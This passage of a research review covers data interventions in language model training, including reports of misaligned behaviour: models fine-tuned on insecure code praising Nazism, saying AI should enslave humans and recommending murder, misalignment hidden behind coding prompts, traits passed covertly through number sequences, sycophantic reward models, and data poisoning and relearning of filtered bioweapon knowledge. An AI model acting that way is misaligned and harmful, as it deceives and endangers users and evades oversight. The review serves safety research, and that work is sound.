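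Curation also raised Normal accuracy, so these models became better at judging content, not just less sensitive to style. Quantity alone does not explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement, while training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat the best previous open model on average across six benchmarks. Still, the curated set is roughly 350 times as large as Wang and colleagues' set, and it took human labour that patterning does not need. Patterning makes better use of a fixed dataset, and developers could apply it to a curated one, though nobody has yet shown that this helps.

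### What the benchmark scores leave open

Wang and colleagues used the same RM-Bench prompts to define the target and to measure success. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they consulted it when choosing the targets and their strength. Calculating the weights on half of the RM-Bench prompts and testing on the other half would give a cleaner estimate.

Even a clean estimate would be little help in predicting how the reward model behaves in use. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has disappeared, moved to another feature, or been overcorrected. The paper lists RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 among the benchmarks with this limitation. A language model trained to score highly on the reward model produces new answers, which can exploit flaws that the fixed answers don't reveal.

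They demonstrated the problem by training a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but it also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice scores did not change. Wang and colleagues do not report training a language model with their patterned reward model, so a similar shift could have gone unnoticed.

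*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that even five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, had biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). A simple correction to the models' activations reduced the length bias but did not work well on sycophancy. Style is thus an easier test for patterning than the biases that matter more for safety. It is also unusually easy to specify, because a benchmark can change an answer's style while keeping its content.

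The experiment provides even less evidence about internal structure. The observables were benchmark losses, and Wang and colleagues judged the retrained models by accuracy alone. They did not look for a mechanism that responds to length before or after retraining. The new model may have stopped using length, or it may still use it and have learned something else that works in the opposite direction. The results on harmless requests suggest the second, at least in that domain. A model that ignored length would have similar accuracy on Easy and Hard, but the patterned model scored 52.2% on Easy and 89.1% on Hard.

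Sun and colleagues' method could help test whether patterning removed the mechanism, since they also found formatting features in a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, one of the models to which the patterning weights transferred. Researchers could look for length features in the same way, then switch them off in the original and patterned models. If the mechanism is gone, the patterned model's scores should change much less than the original's.

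## Removing or adding documents in pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, when the network learns to predict the next token in hundreds of billions of tokens of general text. Developers usually change the data at this stage by choosing documents by topic. Unlike patterning, this does not involve measuring how the network responds to each example, so it takes little enough compute to use on models with billions of parameters.

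### Filtering out a hazardous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that know little about biological weapons and cannot easily learn more. They were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A few hundred more training steps are usually enough to undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

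The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total.

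The main test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. In another version of the test, where the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, so the experiment cannot show whether filtering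 would keep expert knowledge out of a much stronger model.

To test how much training would undo the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. However, the fine-tuning on biological threats took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. The researchers think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

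The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and did well when given the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together.

All these tests measure the models' answers. O'Brien and colleagues cite the argument that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the circuitry for the harmful behaviour. This inference is reasonable, but slow relearning could have other causes. They also leave open what a lack of knowledge looks like inside a network.

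### What a topic filter misses

A document about one subject can contain a few sentences about another. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases quoted in English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

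For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for document filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models get better at any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which other text can also teach, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject and so lose more when text about it is removed.

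A more recent result is less encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of all tokens, from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, then made the model as good at predicting such papers as one trained on unfiltered data. A model trained with token filtering instead needed 230,000 tokens to reach the same level.

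These figures probably make filtering look weaker than it is. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, so the fine-tuning may have taught the filtered model the style of research papers as well as the missing medicine. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia, then fine-tuned and tested on articles of the same kind. Its filtered model needed 85 million tokens to catch up, although it was only a quarter of the size. The number of tokens needed to undo a filter therefore depends heavily on the test and is not a fixed property of the model.

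Glarou and Jaggi also made relearning harder. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical documents. Catching up then took 2.09 million PubMed tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and performance on general text hardly changed. In their smallest model, the advantage over filtering alone was only threefold. This method is more than a data intervention because it trains the network against some documents instead of just leaving them out.

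### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Knowledge may be easier to filter out than a tendency to behave in a certain way. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained with it. They suspect that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, while tendencies do not depend on precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

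Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they removed the 9.30% of the pretraining data that was about AI or hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

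The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In one, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers wrote the artificial documents to match the 2,671 questions that were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. They held back the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

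| Pretraining data | Questions matched by documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the model still saw all the bad ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, which a model trained on filtered data would rarely see. The held-out results also show that the model had not merely memorised answers. But both sets of questions came from the same language model and had the same format, so they are a limited test of how far the behaviour generalises.

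Each question has two options, so random guessing would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% could therefore come from models with little preference either way, which makes them weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model misaligned. The 9% score is much harder to explain by guessing.

The models then went through the usual training that turns a language model into an assistant, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so the effect of the added documents lasted through this training. However, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of those documents before assistant training did not predict their effect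 afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

The documents were nearly as effective when added only in the last 1% of pretraining. This required about a tenth as many documents, and after assistant training the rate of misaligned choices was two percentage points higher than when documents were included throughout pretraining.

Across seven benchmarks, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored two to four percentage points lower on average than the ordinary model. Some losses were larger: when the documents were present throughout training, the score fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense. Tice and colleagues could do only one training run for each kind of data, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

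This study also measured only behaviour. The model may have formed a new mechanism for weighing such choices, or simply learned that the "AI assistant" character picks the cooperative option. The researchers released all four models, so others could compare their internals.

Better scores on such questions may not carry over to conversation. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI reads a dataset and predicts which kinds of misalignment it will cause. Removing the examples it flagged improved models' multiple-choice answers in most cases but showed no clear benefit in open-ended conversation. The documents about well-behaved AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. However, the mix of pretraining data did affect how widely such misalignment spread in the small artificial setting of *Examining the Impact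 of Data and Training Methods* (2026).

### Choosing where the network stores what it learns

Filtering depends on accurate labels. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who wants to discard less harmless text must accept missing more hazardous documents.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced another use for the labels. In ordinary training, an example can change any weight that affected the network's output. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example's label, so examples of a chosen kind update only a chosen part of the network. Developers can then delete that part.

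Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. In a model with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 other units in each layer for the unwanted subject. Training then followed a different rule for each kind of example:

- **Unwanted subject:** The whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
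- **Other subjects:** The reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled:** The whole network makes the prediction, and any weight can change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The 2024 method had instead masked gradients as they passed back through the activations, which also distorted the updates to earlier layers and let more of the unwanted subject into the other weights.

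They tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one experiment they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The share that leaked into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

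The proposed explanation is that labelled examples first make the reserved weights good at Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish then mostly updates those same weights. To check this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with complete labels and measured its gradients without any masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved part than in the rest. The filtering studies lack this kind of direct measurement inside the network. The difference in size does not fully explain the result, because the other weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. The researchers think the direction of the gradients probably matters too.

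They also used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with it. After RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject, relearning took only 13 million tokens. With masking, the model needed about 5% more computing to learn everything else equally well.

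Roland and colleagues gave each unwanted subject its own small module alongside the main network. When they labelled all the data, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. When they labelled only half, the filtered model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the model with deleted modules was as good as one 60% of the way through. Gradually turning a deleted module back on restored performance on its subject to the normal level and left general performance unchanged, which is good causal evidence that the knowledge depends on the module.

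These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted masking to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They copied the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, weakened the originals, and trained with masks so that the copies took over the hazardous subject. Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion parameters, lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 percentage points and changed its score on a general knowledge benchmark by less than three points.

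Some hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts that the masked training never changed, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light round of RMU. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated only with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3%. But their procedure restores the copied experts for the fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model cannot do that, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of their fine-tuning.

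All three methods offer more control over internal structure than filtering does, but they get it by changing the update rule as well as the data. Modules and copied experts also change the architecture. Developers can choose where the network stores a subject, but training still determines how the network computes its answers there. For example, masks could not have made the bracket networks learn nesting instead of counting, because every training string fits both rules, so no label could assign it to just one of them.

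### Patterns spread over many documents

Wang and Murfet object in general to choosing data by topic. They argue that a single mode, one of the paired patterns in the singular value decomposition, appears in many separate examples, so simple filtering may fail to remove it or may disturb other modes. They give this as a reason to use patterning, but do not test the argument.

The induction circuit supports the objection as it applies to filtering by topic, but not to simple rules in general. Words repeat in news stories, scientific abstracts and computer code alike, so no list of topics would have picked out the tokens that teach copying, but Şahin and colleagues' rule about repeated pairs did pick them out.

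For factual knowledge, the evidence supports only part of the objection. Short passages of medical knowledge get past document filters, and filters perform badly when many labels are missing. But Rathi and Radford greatly reduced the problem by using finer labels, without measuring a network's response to each example. Even the document filter in *Deep Ignorance* brought scores on one test of hazardous knowledge down to chance. Subjects such as virology have a distinctive vocabulary, which makes most of the relevant text easy to find.

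The concern about disturbing other modes is better supported. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their filtered model of about 1 billion parameters predicted the correct answers to exam questions. Its loss was higher than an unfiltered model's by 1.27 on medicine, the intended target, by 0.44 on biology, and by only 0.03 on general subjects. Medicine and biology share many facts and documents, so some of the damage to biology may be unavoidable however developers choose the data.

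The objection is probably strongest for tendencies. After Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, their model still chose the misaligned action in 22% of the held-out questions. Some of these choices may be guesses, but a model could also learn to value self-preservation or power from novels and history books, which a filter for text about AI would not remove. Adding documents doesn't require finding every source of the tendency, but the old tendency may remain alongside the new one.

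None of these studies compares a topic filter with selection by susceptibility, so nobody knows whether patterning would find the examples that filters miss. Researchers could test this on a small model trained on text filtered to remove medical content. They would measure which of the remaining passages most affect the model's loss on medical questions, remove those passages and train again. They would also train a second model after removing the same amount of text, but choosing the passages that the medical classifier ranked next. If the first model did worse than the second on medical questions and equally well on biology, the result would support Wang and Murfet's claim.

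## Narrow training data with broad or hidden effects

Two discoveries from 2025 show that developers who choose training data by topic can badly misjudge what a network will learn from it. In one, training on a few thousand samples of flawed code changed how language models answered questions about people and power. In the other, a model acquired another model's preferences from lists of numbers.

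### Insecure code and questions that have nothing to do with code

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a small dataset. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also began to praise Nazi ideology, give users harmful advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. A second model judged 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, to be misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's answers. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was nearly absent in weaker models, but the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50%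 of the time.

The eight questions make the effect look larger than it generally is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues' controls help identify what in the data caused the misalignment. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment. The researchers suspect that the implied intent matters, since an assistant that slips flaws into code without mentioning them looks malicious. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not have the same effect. Such a model does what users ask, while the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests but volunteered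 harmful answers to harmless ones.

Narrow data can have broad effects even when it isn't harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, while popular tastes had no such effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on an outdated classification of birds shifted a model's apparent identity.

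Most of these datasets are artificial and contain only the narrow task, unlike most real training data. OpenAI researchers tested more realistic cases (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the researchers mixed insecure code with good code, broad misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the examples were insecure. A few bad examples in a large, varied dataset would therefore probably not cause it, although the threshold may differ for other kinds of data.

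### Persona features

The OpenAI researchers also looked for the internal change behind the behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. They then split the model's activations into 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Sun and colleagues used to find formatting features in reward models. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning. They added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers.

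The most effective feature appears to represent a toxic character. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than Li and colleagues had for their attention heads, which predicted a network's rule but often did not implement it. The feature was also more active in every misaligned model the OpenAI team examined, and its activity sometimes rose before problems appeared in the sampled answers.

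Several findings suggest that fine-tuning uses structure already built during pretraining. The autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, which has had no assistant training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the broad misalignment of a 14-billion-parameter model to a small set of directions present before fine-tuning. In the artificial setting of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, pretraining on a larger share of misaligned examples made later misalignment spread further. For the harder of two tasks, the change on other tasks rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the change on the trained task.

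If this is right, the effect of a data intervention depends on what the network already contains, and the same 6,000 examples could affect two models differently. The kind of example also matters. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on wrong advice makes them recommend harmful actions. A single toxic persona would not obviously produce that difference.

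### Why the broad solution wins

A model could learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. This narrow solution fits the data as well as general malice does, much as counting and nesting both fit the bracket strings, so the question is why training leads to the broad one.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with an added penalty for changing its behaviour in other domains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally, which shows that a narrow solution exists. The same researchers' conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned across domains, is measurably more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.

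This resembles the preference for simple solutions in singular learning theory, but stability and efficiency are different measures from the LLC. Estimating the LLC of both kinds of model would test whether the theory explains the preference. Researchers would then also have examples of both solutions, as Wang and Murfet did in the bracket task, and could look for ordinary training data that favours the narrow one.

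The explanation is not settled. One account is that the model infers what kind of author would write such examples, and that this inference affects everything it writes. Another is that the weight changes that help most with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too, which would make the broad effect a by-product of optimisation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that supporters of rival explanations have tested them on different models and datasets, so the results cannot show which is right. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict the effect.

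### A repair that passes the tests

Emergent misalignment looks easy to reverse. The OpenAI team found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed it from a model that had learned to write insecure code, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When the same questions followed a coding-related system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of them. The extra data had removed the behaviour from most contexts, but not from those that resembled the insecure-code training.

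Betley and colleagues had seen a milder form of this. Their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when the question asked for a reply formatted as Python code. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and the misalignment was strongest when they phrased the test questions like the training examples.

Adding good data, like any data intervention, can lower the rate of a behaviour either by changing the mechanism behind it or by restricting the conditions that trigger it. Testers can't tell which happened from the average score, and can find out only if they know which conditions to try. In these experiments they knew, because they had chosen the harmful data themselves.

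### Preferences hidden in numbers

A careful reader could have found the security flaws in the insecure code. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used training data without any such clue. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had this "teacher" continue thousands of number sequences. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Sequences from a teacher without the instruction, or with an instruction to love another animal, did not produce this shift. The researchers call the effect subliminal learning.

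Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way. For the teacher, Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The students still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

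In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school math problems. The researchers discarded wrong answers and everything a language model judged even slightly suspicious, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's work. Even so, about 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and some recommended murder.

### Why a shared starting point matters

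Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for part of this. The idea is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both start from the same weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by t. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One gradient step on that input changes the student's weights by

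s = α JᵀJt

where α is a small positive number. The inner product of the two changes is

t · s = α‖Jt‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the input is about, unless the teacher's outputs on that input have not changed at all. Since t was a step that lowered the teacher's training loss, s lowers that loss as well, at least slightly. A student trained on numbers can in this way get better at a task it has never seen.

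The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and correcting those differences won't necessarily move the student along t.

The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, which come from different companies, did not reliably pass preferences to each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that these two share a starting point. The researchers also trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with some extra, meaningless outputs. A student that started from the same weights learned to match only those extra outputs, on random images, and could then recognise digits with high accuracy.

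The theorem covers one small training step, but the students went through the data ten times, and the owl teacher had received an instruction instead of training. There is a more direct account of what happens inside the networks when the teacher is instructed. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning gives the student a vector pointing in a similar direction.

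Papers disagree about whether teacher and student must have the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the order and source of the pretraining data, the size of the model and its architecture, and found that teacher and student need not share any of them. The earlier *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a common starting point is required, because teacher and student must share the internal structures that turn a preference into slightly different numbers. This argument fails if similar training data sometimes produce the same structures in models with different starting weights, since a trait could then pass between them.

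The effect is also less consistent in open-weight models, where preferences for some animals pass to the student and others don't, than in OpenAI's models, where it is reliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check this explanation in the models where the effect is strongest. The digit classifier result suggests that LoRA is not the only cause.

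### Looking for the trait in the data

Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait in the filtered data by reading the most common answers themselves and by asking a language model to classify them. Neither method worked reliably. They also put the training examples into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt, and its preferences did not change, although fine-tuning it on the data did transmit the trait.

Inspecting examples one at a time, whether by person or machine, is therefore a weak safeguard for text that another model wrote. This matters for data steering because adding model-written examples is one of the easiest ways to do it. Avoiding such text would not fully solve the problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that biases a student by selecting the pairs in existing preference data that agree best with a biased teacher. Every pair could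 look ordinary, since the bias comes from the selection.

Other kinds of inspection work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the student's acquired trait without access to the training data. It does this by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions that represent particular words. It also cites work that recovered a teacher's trait by searching for a prompt that explains the data.

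The measurements behind patterning might in principle work before training. If the observable is the student's preference for owls, a number sequence's susceptibility depends on whether weight settings that predict the sequence better also produce a stronger preference for owls. The theorem gives some reason to expect this link when the teacher and student share a starting point. None of these studies tested it, and a developer would have to think of measuring a preference for owls.

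### Choosing small edits with influence functions

Subliminal learning is an accidental effect of copying another model. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a hidden effect on purpose. They used influence functions in reverse to find slight changes to existing training examples that should push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. They were studying data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, but their method also tests whether calculated data interventions work.

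Researchers working with small image classifiers edited 0.2% of the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, and tried to make the classifier give a particular image a chosen wrong label. The probability of that label rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which it was the classifier's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

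Language models were much harder to steer. In a small model trained on children's stories, the edits usually shifted probabilities in the intended direction but changed which of two words ranked higher at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. Models trained on a simple cipher barely changed when they were already confident of the right answer. The method worked best at amplifying tendencies the model already had, which is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning on insecure code also draws on an existing persona.

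Edits calculated for one kind of image classifier sometimes worked on another, but weakly, and better in one direction than in the other. The effect also faded when Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer. In their main image experiments, they repeated only the last of ten passes through the data, and retraining from scratch generally weakened the result. They conclude that there is no good evidence that such edits would survive a full training run.

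That finding matters for patterning, which also assumes that measurements around a finished network apply to a new one. Wang and Murfet trained their new networks from the start and still got clear effects, but they changed the weight of a large part of the data, so their success may have depended more on the size of the intervention than on the precision of the calculation. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or removing the examples.

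### Changing the context around the same examples

Betley and colleagues' educational control suggests that a request for insecure code can prevent broad misalignment, so developers may be able to keep their examples and change only the text around them. Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method, inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, they start each example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

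In a simple test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the instruction to speak Spanish, the model later reliably answered in French.

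The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested it on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unpopular tastes. In all three cases, adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. A description of subtly flawed code also worked, but a similar sentence that didn't mention the flaws did not, so the effect depends on the instruction's meaning, not just its presence.

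They attribute this to the instruction making the examples less surprising. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks by a factor of nine, which puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. To test this, the researchers first taught a model the invented facts that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these facts worked as inoculations after this training but not before it.

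Inoculation prompting is a data intervention because it edits the training examples. It is the best evidence in this area that someone who understands an unwanted effect can prevent it with little effort, but it may leave behind the kind of conditional behaviour that the coding prompt exposed. After inoculation, instructions such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though they did not call for it and had not appeared in training. Tan and colleagues have no explanation for this.

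Later work has improved inoculation prompting and identified its limits. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) argues that if every example includes the instruction, the model gets no training on the wanted behaviour without it. Leaving 5% of the dataset as examples with neither the instruction nor the unwanted trait substantially reduced leakage and preserved more of the wanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaced the instruction with a small set of added weights that produce the unwanted trait during training. Averaged over nine test settings, the basic version suppressed the trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did.

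All these versions require developers to know in advance which trait to name. They know the trait for insecure code because Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. A developer with a new dataset first needs a way to find the unwanted effect.

### Predicting the effects of preference data

The company Goodfire says it can predict which behaviours a set of preference pairs will strengthen, find the pairs responsible, and prevent the effect. It describes the method in *Predictive Data Debugging*, and the technical details are in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026).

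Before training, the researchers run both answers of each pair through the model and record the activity of its sparse-autoencoder features. Features that are more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones are likely to grow stronger with training. The researchers group related features into recognisable behaviours, then look for those favoured across much of the dataset (a global analysis) and those favoured only in answers to a certain kind of request (a prompt-specific analysis).

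They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a separate reward model. The global predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Goodfire's announcement features this figure prominently but omits that the prompt-specific predictions accounted for only 58%. The prompt-specific predictions matter most for finding unexpected effects, because a group of similar prompts often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, and a general test would probably miss its effect.

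Both figures also come from prompts in Dolci itself. They show that the method predicts the model's behavior on requests like those in its training, but they don't test whether it predicts emergent misalignment, which is a change in behavior on other kinds of requests.

The case studies are more informative than the correlations, because they include attempts to repair what the analysis found.

| What DPO on Dolci increased | Result of the best intervention |
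|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Reversed fairly consistently in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Invented links in answers on sensitive topics | Fell reliably, but not to the level before DPO |
| Praise for users' nonsensical physics | Fell on average, not statistically reliable |
| A bizarre genre of fan fiction | Fell on average, not statistically reliable |
| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | Fell on average, not statistically reliable |

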